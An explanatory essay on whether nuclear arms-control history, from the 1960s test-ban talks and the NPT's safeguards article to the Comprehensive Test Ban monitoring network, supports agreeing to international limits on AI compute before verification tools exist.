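# Nuclear nonproliferation treaties as a model for governing AI that cannot yet be monitored

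## What it means to sign before compliance can be checked

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise by inspecting civilian nuclear sites. It now monitors more than 700, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). But the NPT's safeguards article left the inspection procedures to later agreements, and Robichaud, in the magazine *Asterisk* (2023), judges that the early treaty lacked effective verification.

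Some people who want international limits on artificial intelligence see nuclear treaties as a precedent. They want governments to cap the computing power used to build new AI models, or to pause work on the most advanced ones. A common objection is that nobody could tell whether a rival was keeping such a promise. But if states could make commitments on nuclear weapons before working out the inspections, perhaps they could do the same for AI. Others draw the opposite lesson from the same decades, that governments signed nuclear agreements because they had the tools to check them.

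Here, verification means gathering evidence and using it to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement. Monitoring means collecting that evidence through inspectors, sensors, records or satellites. Safeguards are the inspections, accounting and surveillance that the IAEA uses to check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons.

### How a civilian programme can serve a weapon

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes getting this material as the hardest step, and designing and assembling the bomb as relatively simple. Both ways of getting it use processes that are also part of ordinary nuclear power. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium.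 Reactor fuel usually needs a modest increase and a weapon a much larger one, but an operator can rearrange the centrifuges that make fuel so that they make weapon-usable uranium. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as it runs, and can be used in a weapon once it has been separated from the used fuel, a treatment called reprocessing.

A state with a large power programme may hold most of what a weapon programme needs without having broken any rule. Robichaud points out that the NPT gives states wide latitude to run their own enrichment and reprocessing plants. Inspectors look for diversion (the removal of declared material from peaceful use) and for undeclared facilities (sites that a state was obliged to report but did not). Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation, which in Baker's view makes them unusually easy to track.

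### What a training run is

Computing power, or compute, is the nearest thing AI has to fissile material. Developers train a model by passing data through it on many specialised processors (AI chips) at once and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights. Each training run produces a file of weights that anyone who holds it can copy. The same chips can also run the finished model to answer questions, which is called inference. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a mathematical model of an AI pause between two countries, divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, research that makes AI models stronger and research that makes them safer.

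Large training runs are physically hard to hide. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (Mint, 2026) estimates that training a model well beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, though it concedes that a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect. It is harder to tell what the chips in a large building are doing. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) observes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Robichaud adds that nuclear inspectors try to keep peaceful material out of military hands, while AI safety experts worry just as much about powerful civilian systems that do not do what their makers intended.

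### Detecting a breach and answering it

Verification ends in a finding, and enforcement is whatever governments then do about it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists the IAEA's core powers as inspecting facilities, verifying that states are not building weapons, and reporting violations to the United Nations Security Council. After Iran's secret nuclear programme came to light in 2002, governments imposed sanctions and negotiated the 2015 deal, from which the United States later withdrew.

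Detection is of little use if it comes too late for anyone to respond. Daley argues that an AI monitoring system that finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained the model and copied it "provides information, not a warning". Gan tries to estimate the time available to respond. In the model's worked example, two countries pause frontier training while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. A rival that is six months behind and starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. If it waits until month 24, it needs only 5.74 months because it has more compute by then. Once the time needed falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9, deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the agreement is worth to at least one of the parties. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so they are not forecasts.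 The example is useful because it shows how an agreement can fail even if its monitoring works as well as it did at signing, since the parties have less and less time to act on what they find.

### The case for committing first

The argument from the nuclear precedent has three premises and a conclusion.

1. In the 1960s states bound themselves to nuclear limits at a time when the means of checking them were weak or missing.
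2. The commitments created a demand for inspection, brought it money and staff, and gave inspectors a legal authority that they would not otherwise have had.
3. AI is enough like the nuclear case for the same order of events to work again.
4. So governments can agree limits on AI without waiting for finished verification tools.

The numbered argument above is a reconstruction, and several writers hold parts of it. Robichaud, who co-leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons and existential risk, comes closest to holding all of it. He describes the NPT in its early years as "more signal than barrier", traces how the rules tightened over three decades, and tells people who want to manage AI risk not to despair if the first regulations look too weak. Baker finds that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. International inspections began with research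 reactors and grew to cover all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake. For AI, Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system and giving governments legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they have the will. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* uses the NPT to support a narrower point. It leaves many details to annexes and cites the NPT, whose inspection arrangements states also settled outside the treaty text.

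The weakest premise seems to be that commitment produced the inspections. In Robichaud's own account, shocks drove much of the progress, first India's nuclear test in 1974 and then the discovery in 1991 of a secret weapons programme in Iraq. India had not joined the treaty, so its test did not breach it. Having a treaty already in place probably gave governments something to strengthen once they were alarmed, but that is a smaller claim, and it makes the AI version of the argument depend on a warning that arrives in time and does limited damage. Robichaud includes this condition when he writes that rules can grow stronger "assuming sufficient warning signs".

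Baker's evidence is also limited because it concerns a weak verification system that grew into a strong one, not a promise with no checking behind it. Baker thinks that good monitoring and verification seem necessary for enforceable AI agreements. When checking is poor, a party has less to fear from cheating and more reason to cheat before the others do, and the others are less likely to stop it.

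### The reply that the technology came first

The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* (June 2026) takes the opposite view, that verification technology had to come first. The host, Tristan Harris, says Cold War rivals could not trust each other's promises. They had to be able to count warheads and tell a power plant from a weapon, and "none of that was possible until we built the technology". His guest Tim Fist, of the Institute for Progress, a policy organisation, gives two cases in which "a technology enabled an agreement to happen". One is the network of seismic stations that can detect underground nuclear tests. The other is CargoScan, an X-ray system used for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. CargoScan imaged rail cars as they left a Soviet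 missile factory and measured the diameter of the missile inside, which showed whether it was a banned type without revealing the rest of its design.

Many people working on AI verification consider it important for reaching and keeping international agreements. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) says verification technologies enabled nuclear coordination, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects effective mechanisms to catalyze agreements, as they have before. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Quantify* that an arms control agreement is "only as strong as its ability to verify compliance". The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that a signatory that cannot check on the others has an incentive to assume the worst of them and cheat in turn.

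Harris's account is wrong as a history of the NPT, since states signed in 1968 without effective means of checking compliance. Fist's examples are better, though they involve more than a clever instrument. Baker describes the scanner at such a factory as one part of a site with a monitored perimeter fence, a few designated exits, and 30 foreign monitors living nearby. The monitors relied on visual inspection, length measurements and weight sensors, and used X-rays only when necessary. The scanner could work because the treaty had put those people at the gate. The comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996 is an even more awkward example, because its sensors work but it has never entered into force. Some of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

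Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, the other guest on the Center for Humane Technology's programme, makes a more modest argument. She says governments need not agree yet on what they want to restrict, but the tools should be ready when they do. Someone who favours committing first could accept nearly all of that and would fund the same research. The remaining disagreement is whether missing tools are a good reason to delay signing.

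### Inspecting a state and checking a rival

Part of the trouble is that the two readings draw on different halves of nuclear history. In September 2026 Panda and McKeon, in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), complained that AI thinkers move freely between two practices that have little in common. (Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, has also criticised the wider analogy in an essay with Chris LaRoche.)

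The IAEA does what has been called intra-state verification. Its inspectors try to establish that a country's civilian nuclear industry really is civilian. Their core task is the timely detection of any diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the IAEA's figure for the approximate amount at which a weapon can no longer be ruled out. A state fails to comply if it refuses safeguards or if inspectors catch it violating them. Writers on AI usually have this model in mind when they imagine an agency inspecting how data centres inside a country use their chips.

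Inter-state verification is the checking of limits that states, often rivals, have agreed with one another. Panda and McKeon find that it has no general form. The parties write a protocol for each agreement and then judge whether what they observe fits the restrictions. Verification can be extremely intrusive, as under the INF Treaty, or entirely remote, as with the sensors that detect nuclear tests. AMC Insights (2026), drawing on arms control datasets, reports that in treaties between two states the parties almost always inspect each other. An institution does the inspecting in only 4.9 per cent of these cases, compared with 47.4 per cent for treaties among many states. Mutual visits become unmanageable among a hundred or more governments, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politics.

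The best evidence for committing before compliance can be checked comes from the NPT, but that treaty placed few demands on the strongest powers. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their own arsenals and worked together to stop other countries from building any. An AI limit between the United States and China would have to restrain the leaders themselves. When Washington and Moscow first limited their own missiles in 1972, they relied on national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors that each side already operated. Baker records that the earliest of these treaties had no other verification measures. The record between rivals therefore somewhat favors having at least a crude means of verification before signing. The AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 avoid this problem because they restrain neither country.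 War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that they include no verification or enforcement.

### Three meanings of "cannot be monitored"

The claim that AI "cannot be monitored", or that nuclear programmes once could not be, can mean any of three things, and signing a treaty has a different effect in each case.

Saying that AI cannot yet be monitored may mean that no instrument exists to do it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says this of AI behaviour. It argues that experts can measure a missile against an objective standard but have no comparable way to detect a model's harmful behaviour before it happens, and that research into the inner workings of models has not produced evidence all experts would accept. The prospects are better for monitoring compute. Egan says that early research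 can begin to distinguish training from inference by signals such as a chip's energy use and activity, without accessing the data. MIRI's draft agreement cites an estimate of two to five years for ideal verification tools, with less secure ones available in months. An agreement can fund this work and make it more urgent, but cannot guarantee that it will succeed.

Inspectors may also have a working instrument but no right to take it where it is needed. The IAEA was in this position for years. Its standard agreements concentrated on the sites that states declared, and as Baker recounts, the system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors wider access, but only in the states that chose to accept it, about 140 by Robichaud's count. AI chips already on the market present a similar gap. According to Egan, their security features often let an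 operator prove a claim about how it has used them. Nothing compels an operator to do so. Signing a treaty can help directly here, because a treaty can grant access.

Even when the instruments work and some access is on offer, governments may still disagree about how much doubt to accept. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about acceptable uncertainty, not seismologists' estimates. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. A cap on training compute would raise similar questions about how large a secret run the system must catch, with what probability, and how soon. Better sensors narrow the range of reasonable answers, but governments still have to choose one. Panda and McKeon think domestic and international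 politics have obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI.

These obstacles reinforce one another. According to Daley, a government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then cite that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting it would require more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily solve the problem, because software that can spot a forbidden training run in compliance data can also extract a laboratory's secrets from it.

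## Nuclear test bans: limiting the treaty to what could be detected

The dispute over three or seven inspections came near the end of eight years of talks on nuclear testing. For most of that time, the two sides disagreed about whether to settle the ban or its verification first. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the Soviet Union wanted the treaty first and verification afterwards. The United States would not permanently give up testing until it had a control system it trusted.

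Fallout had created the demand for a ban. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll in the Pacific released the energy of about 15 million tons of TNT, almost double the prediction, and gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. By October 1956 the Soviet and American governments had taken opposing positions, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a history of the negotiations on the Federation of American Scientists website. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposed stopping tests immediately and without international controls, arguing that other countries would detect any nuclear explosion. President Eisenhower replied that only explosions of the largest weapons were certain to be detected.

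### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Eisenhower was right about underground tests. A buried explosion shakes the ground, and seismometers can detect the shaking thousands of kilometres away. But earthquakes of the same strength happen every day, so analysts still have to identify the source of a signal. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, explains the physical difference. An explosion pushes outward on the rock almost equally in all directions and sends out mainly compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slip past each other, which generates shear waves along the whole break. Strong recordings show the difference, but noise from wind, ocean waves and traffic can hide it in weak ones.

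In July and August 1958 scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to design a control system. They proposed 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land, ten on ships, and aircraft flights to sample the air. They also accepted that inspectors would have to visit the sites of some events that the instruments could not classify. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), points out how little evidence they had. Only one underground nuclear explosion had given them seismic measurements, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada named Rainier. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 to 15.)

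That October the United States set off several more underground explosions, and five of them produced significant seismic waves. American seismologists concluded that small tests were considerably harder to detect and identify than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When the two delegations finally discussed it, in November and December 1959, they drew different formulas from it for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

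- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, so the disagreement mattered mostly for small explosions. Half a unit of magnitude greatly changes the number of earthquakes stronger than a small explosion, because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The Geneva experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide exceed the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the figure at 25,000, and the Soviet delegation's final report put it at 3,000.

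The Soviet scientists had reached their result partly by leaving out the smaller explosions and the readings from stations they considered unreliable. The Americans used all the data and accused the Soviets of distorting the numbers. Barth finds the same split on nearly every technical question, including the quality of the American seismograph, on which no scientist took the other side's position. The new measurements were uncertain enough to support either government's position, so they did not settle the political argument.

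### Muffling a blast

The estimates had a second weakness. In 1958 physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, worked out how a tester might hide an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In a tightly packed hole, the blast crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outward, which produces strong seismic waves. If the cavity is big enough, the pressure on its walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less of the energy becomes seismic waves, an effect seismologists call decoupling.

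A panel of American government advisers examined the idea in March 1959 (Berkner, *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*). It concluded that a tester could cut the signal by a factor of ten or more, and noted that one recent American test, which no one had tried to muffle, had given a signal ten times weaker than another of similar yield. In theory the factor could reach about 700. At that factor, if the Geneva network could detect unmuffled explosions of five kilotons and above, a tester could hide one of 3,500 kilotons.

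The panel's own figures for the cavity make that number look much less alarming. Hiding a one-kiloton explosion required a cavity with a radius of 33 metres and a volume of 150,000 cubic metres, and the volume grew in proportion to the yield. Hiding 3,500 kilotons would therefore take more than 500 million cubic metres. Washing out a cavity for even seven kilotons in a salt deposit would take six months to a year and cost between four and seven million dollars. The panel also admitted that it knew nothing about how often rock contains cracks that would spoil the effect.

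Decoupling had defenders on both sides of the test-ban debate. The physicist Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a ban, defended the theory before the Soviet delegation alongside Albert Latter, one of its originators and an opponent of a ban. The Soviet scientists dismissed it as speculation. Later experiments confirmed the principle, but the early theory had greatly exaggerated the effect. By 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that decoupling weakened low-frequency seismic waves by a factor of about 70, but high-frequency waves by a factor of only seven to ten. It considered the method a credible threat only below ten kilotons. The negotiators of 1959 did not have this evidence, and they were arguing about whether a cheat could conceal an explosion many times the size of the one at Hiroshima.

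### A pause without controls, and a quota for inspections

While the experts argued, the three nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, refrained from testing from November 1958 until September 1961. They relied on public statements, with no treaty or control system. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but it still did not test. France, which had made no such promise, tested four times in 1960 and 1961.

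On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. The United States followed within two weeks. The encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives a record 178 tests for 1962. An unchecked promise between rivals had held for almost three years, longer than Eisenhower's argument would suggest. But it ended with almost no warning, and because a nuclear test takes more than two days to prepare, the Soviet Union must have been getting ready while the pause was still in effect.

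The formal negotiations had meanwhile narrowed to a dispute about inspections. The United States and Britain first argued that scientific evidence should determine how many inspections the treaty allowed. As detection improved, the United States lowered its demand to seven a year. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three, and argued that national monitoring posts and unmanned seismic stations made foreign inspectors unnecessary.

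Seismology could not settle the choice between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the instruments left 70 doubtful events a year in the Soviet Union. If inspectors picked sites at random, seven visits would give them a 10 per cent chance of visiting the site of a single secret test, and three visits about a 4 per cent chance. They would do better by going to the most suspicious events first. No seismologist could tell a government whether a 4 per cent risk would deter its rival or how much harm one undetected test would do. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks about the lessons for AI, adds that every visit was also an opportunity for espionage, so each side was weighing a different danger.

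A compromise at five would probably not have been enough. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, who would serve on the teams and which events would justify a visit.

### The 1963 treaty and what watched it

The negotiators broke the deadlock by dropping underground tests from the agreement. In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed a ban on atmospheric testing. In 1962 their governments offered a ban on all but underground tests, which the Soviet Union rejected. Then, on 2 July 1963, Premier Nikita Khrushchev called for a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. According to FAS, both sides agreed that they could police a ban in these environments with their existing systems. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July and produced a treaty within ten days. The three governments signed it on 5 August,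 and it entered into force on 10 October.

This speed is good evidence that the treaty's narrow scope made agreement possible, but narrow scope alone cannot have been enough. Moscow had rejected much the same bargain a year earlier, and detection technology does not seem to have changed since then. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came between the refusal and the acceptance.

The treaty also bans "any other nuclear explosion" besides weapon tests, because outsiders could not tell a peaceful blast from a military one without additional controls. But it allows underground explosions that do not spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that conducts them.

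The treaty has no inspection clause. Each side relied on its own national technical means, as the superpowers did again when they limited their missiles in 1972. At Geneva in 1958, the experts had agreed on several ways to recognise explosions that were not underground, including sound waves, radioactive debris and radio signals. They were less prepared to detect explosions in space. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* records that they discussed promising methods for very high altitudes but recommended none, because they had no experience of explosions there.

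The United States built the Vela satellites to fill that gap. They carried detectors for the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons that a nuclear explosion gives off in space, and later Velas also watched for the flash of an explosion in the atmosphere. The first pair went into orbit in mid-October 1963, about a week after the treaty took effect. The promise not to test in space therefore came before the dedicated instruments for checking it, but the satellites were about to fly, so this is a much weaker precedent for committing before monitoring is possible than it may appear.

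The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its parties, which was what most of the public had wanted. France and China did not sign, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. Some underground tests also breached the clause on debris. Washington and Moscow each accused the other of letting radioactive material from these tests drift across borders, but the treaty remained in force.

The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. By the usual tallies, states had carried out roughly 550 nuclear tests by the end of 1962, and they have carried out roughly 1,500 since, the great majority of them underground. The Office of Technology Assessment found no decline in testing as a result of the treaties, and noted that they had not prevented the development of new types of warheads. Because the treaty was limited to what governments could detect, weapon designers could continue testing in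 the one environment it left open. This limit probably also weakened the demand for a complete ban, because underground tests did not frighten the public as fallout had.

### Measuring tests underground

The failure to agree on underground tests brought money to research on detecting them. In the late 1950s only a few dozen institutions around the world practised seismology, mostly with paper records that few outsiders saw. The American research programme behind the Vela satellites also paid for seismometers, new networks and experiments on underground explosions.

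By July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union felt able to limit the size of underground weapon tests, and they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped them at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Monitors now had to estimate how large each explosion was, and geology made this difficult. Analysts had calibrated their methods mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot and possibly partly molten rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The cold, solid rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs far less, so without a correction Soviet tests looked much larger than they were.

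Partly because of such doubts, the US Senate did not consent to ratification, though both countries said they would observe the 150-kiloton limit. In 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about ten had central estimates above the limit, depending on the method used. The same methods gave estimates above the limit for about as many American tests. If a country tests right up to a limit, roughly half of the estimates for those tests will be slightly above it by chance.

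The seismic methods of the time had an uncertainty that analysts described as a factor of two. An explosion measured at 150 kilotons could, with 95 per cent confidence, have been anywhere between 75 and 300. Some officials took this to mean that the Soviet Union could test at twice the limit and escape notice. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below. For two such tests the odds fell to about one in 1,600, and for three to one in 64,000. A country could not plan a series of weapon tests on that basis. (Random errors work against a persistent cheat. An error that always points the same way is more useful to one, which is why the geology mattered.)

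The standard for measurement also became stricter. In 1974 American officials had considered an uncertainty of a factor of two adequate. By the late 1980s they had a method called CORRTEX, which times how fast the shock wave crushes a cable lowered into a hole near the bomb. Its uncertainty was a factor of 1.3, and this became the new standard. The Office of Technology Assessment reports a widespread suspicion that officials had chosen the figure because CORRTEX could meet it.

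The Senate withheld consent to ratification because it doubted the measurements, which also kept it from getting data that might have improved them. The treaty's protocol required the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of calibration explosions, but only once the treaty was in force. Many experts questioned the value of this exchange without independent checks, so ratification alone would not have solved the problem. Even so, this is one of the clearest cases in the test-ban record of a legal commitment that would have helped verification.

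Private scientists were among the first to get around the obstacle. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' main test sites. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each government set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while a team from the other country measured the yield there. These measurements gave seismologists the calibration they had lacked.

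The two governments then negotiated much longer verification protocols. Van der Vink and Paine record that the Senate consented to the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, sixteen years after the signing. For most of that time, both governments had apparently kept to the limit without a ratified treaty. Even in 1974, however, they could measure each other's tests roughly from a distance. Even with better verification, the Bush administration said when it submitted the treaty that any further restriction on testing would have to wait for an undefined period of implementation.

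### A complete ban with working sensors

Scientists had been arguing for years about whether a ban on all tests could be verified. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, maintained that networks of seismometers could monitor one, even if a state tried hard to cheat. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a paper from the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, called a verifiable complete ban "a contradiction in terms" because no technology can rule out very small explosions with absolute certainty. That is true, but requiring absolute certainty would rule out almost any arms control agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that some explosions would always be too small to detect reliably, but thought a complete ban could still count as verifiable if its benefits outweighed anything a state could gain from tests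 that small.

Formal negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva produced the text of a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The Conference decides by consensus, which its members failed to reach that August. As IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts, the treaty's supporters then took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September.

The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 321 stations. Of these, 170 record seismic waves, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 detect sound in the oceans, and 80 sample the air for radioactive material. Its designers aimed to detect an explosion of about one kiloton anywhere in the world. After signing the treaty, governments began building and paying for the system through a preparatory commission in Vienna. Most of it now operates, although the treaty has never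 entered into force.

North Korea's six nuclear explosions between 2006 and 2017 have been the system's main test. It detected all of them, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton and took place before many stations were in place. Baker finds no known major failure in the system's record. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) says that high-frequency data from stations closer to the source have also made muffled tests harder to hide.

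The treaty has still not entered into force because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (1 September 2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, but it is not one of the 44 whose ratification is required.

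In the United States, doubts about verification were only part of the difficulty. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. The physicist Sidney Drell had testified that the United States could verify it effectively, but the Federation of American Scientists judged that many seemingly undecided senators had already decided to vote against it. Supporters had started campaigning only a few days before the hearings. Congress had also abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which left it without its own experts on the technical questions.

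The treaty may have had some effect anyway. Countries carried out more than 2,000 tests before it opened for signature and fewer than a dozen in the three decades since, six of them by North Korea. The treaty did not cause all of the decline, because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiators had a text.

That restraint now looks less secure. The Associated Press reports in *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (WTOP News, 2026) that President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests in late 2025 and said he had told the Defense Department to begin testing "on an equal basis". China and Russia say they are keeping to a moratorium, and Russia says it will resume testing only if the United States does so first. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, says its monitoring network can detect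 even a relatively small explosion anywhere in the world. However, the network cannot disprove an accusation about a very small one. Inspectors could visit a suspected site under the treaty only after it enters into force.

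## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1965–1970: signed with its inspection rules unwritten

The 1963 test ban left out the explosions that governments could not reliably identify. Two years later, negotiators in Geneva took up the spread of nuclear weapons and found that some of what they wanted to ban might leave nothing to detect. *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006) gives the example of China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964. Bunn, a lawyer on the American delegation, and his colleagues saw no good way for an inspector to show that the Soviet Union had not given China a weapon design, even if the NPT had been in force by then. The treaty forbids the nuclear powers to hand over weapons or help other countries make them, but it contains no way of checking that they comply.

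Inspectors could at least account for the uranium and plutonium in civilian plants. This accounting became the subject of Article III, which Bunn calls the most difficult issue in the negotiation.

### Inspections that already existed

Under President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan of 1953, the United States gave many countries research reactors and highly enriched uranium to run them. The Soviet Union and France followed. Countries that took American reactors agreed to let American inspectors visit periodically to check that nobody had removed the uranium for weapons.

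The IAEA began work in 1957 and gradually developed its own inspections. In 1961 it issued its first rules, INFCIRC/26, which covered only small reactors. Its members unanimously approved a broader set, INFCIRC/66, in 1965. By 1968 the agency had added procedures for plants that reprocess used fuel and plants that manufacture new fuel, though it had none for enrichment plants.

These rules applied to individual facilities. A state usually accepted inspection of a particular reactor or batch of fuel because the supplier insisted on it. If it then built a second reactor with its own materials and engineers, it did not have to let inspectors in. Goldschmidt observes in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that states were used to accepting limits only in return for help. The NPT would require them to open their entire civilian nuclear industry to inspection, including anything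 they had built themselves.

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up a separate nuclear agency, Euratom, which sent its own inspectors to civilian plants and legally owned the fissile material in them. A declassified history of the American arms control agency, released by the U.S. Department of State (2018), mentions four Euratom facilities that even the host country's officials could not inspect without Euratom's consent.

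The closest precedent was the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American governments opened for signature in February 1967. It bans nuclear weapons from the region and requires its members to negotiate agreements with the IAEA that place their nuclear activities under safeguards. The NPT's negotiators later borrowed its wording and timetable.

### The quarrel over Euratom

The first American draft of the NPT, in August 1965, would have required each party only to "cooperate in facilitating" the application of IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards" to peaceful nuclear activities. The head of the American delegation admitted that this article, unlike the others, did not set out precise obligations. The Soviet draft in September had no safeguards article. In November the UN General Assembly voted 93 to 0 for a treaty without loopholes and with workable provisions to make it effective,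 but did not specify who would carry out inspections.

The Americans used "equivalent" safeguards to mean Euratom's. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors in their plants, partly because some of them might be Soviet citizens. Bunn adds that both governments had doubts about giving up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday. The Soviet Union saw the treaty mainly as a way to keep nuclear weapons out of German hands, and thought Euratom inspections looked like Germany inspecting itself. Moscow was willing to let the IAEA inspect its East European allies if the agency also inspected West Germany, but it refused any inspections of its own plants.

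American officials were divided. Many in the State Department worried about relations with Bonn and Rome. Others saw that an exemption for Western Europe would be hard to limit to that region. One of them, Spurgeon Keeny, warned that it would encourage a "Sovatom" and an "Arabatom".

Participants' accounts of 1966 differ slightly. Bunn recalls that the United States submitted a new draft that year with no inspection article. Roland Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, writes in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the American amendments of March 1966 left the old article unchanged. In either account, neither side had yet proposed a binding text. In November they exchanged one-sentence drafts that both obliged non-nuclear states to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, but the Soviet version named the IAEA and the American version referred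 only to international safeguards.

The deputy director of the American arms control agency suggested a compromise modeled on company auditing. Euratom's inspectors would do the basic work, like a firm's own bookkeepers, and the IAEA would check it periodically, like an outside auditor. In March 1967 the United States put this idea in a new draft of the treaty. Euratom and the IAEA would have three years to agree on how the checking would work, and if they failed, IAEA safeguards would apply automatically. The Europeans came to call such a clause a "guillotine". West Germany's coalition government rejected the draft, though its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, had found it acceptable.

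With the rest of the treaty nearly ready, the United States and the Soviet Union decided to go ahead without Article III. On 24 August 1967 they submitted separate but identical drafts to the Geneva conference. Both drafts left the article blank except for a short heading about international control.

### "Individually or together with other states"

Members of the two delegations had meanwhile been meeting informally. Once, Bunn, Timerbaev and two colleagues took a cable car up a mountain above Montreux. Timerbaev proposed that non-nuclear states should make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". His colleague Antyasov had found the precedent in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which allowed multilateral as well as bilateral agreements. The phrase would let Euratom's members negotiate as a group without the treaty naming Euratom. The result, which Bunn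 described as an agreement to make agreements, would also postpone the argument about how much the IAEA could inspect in Western Europe.

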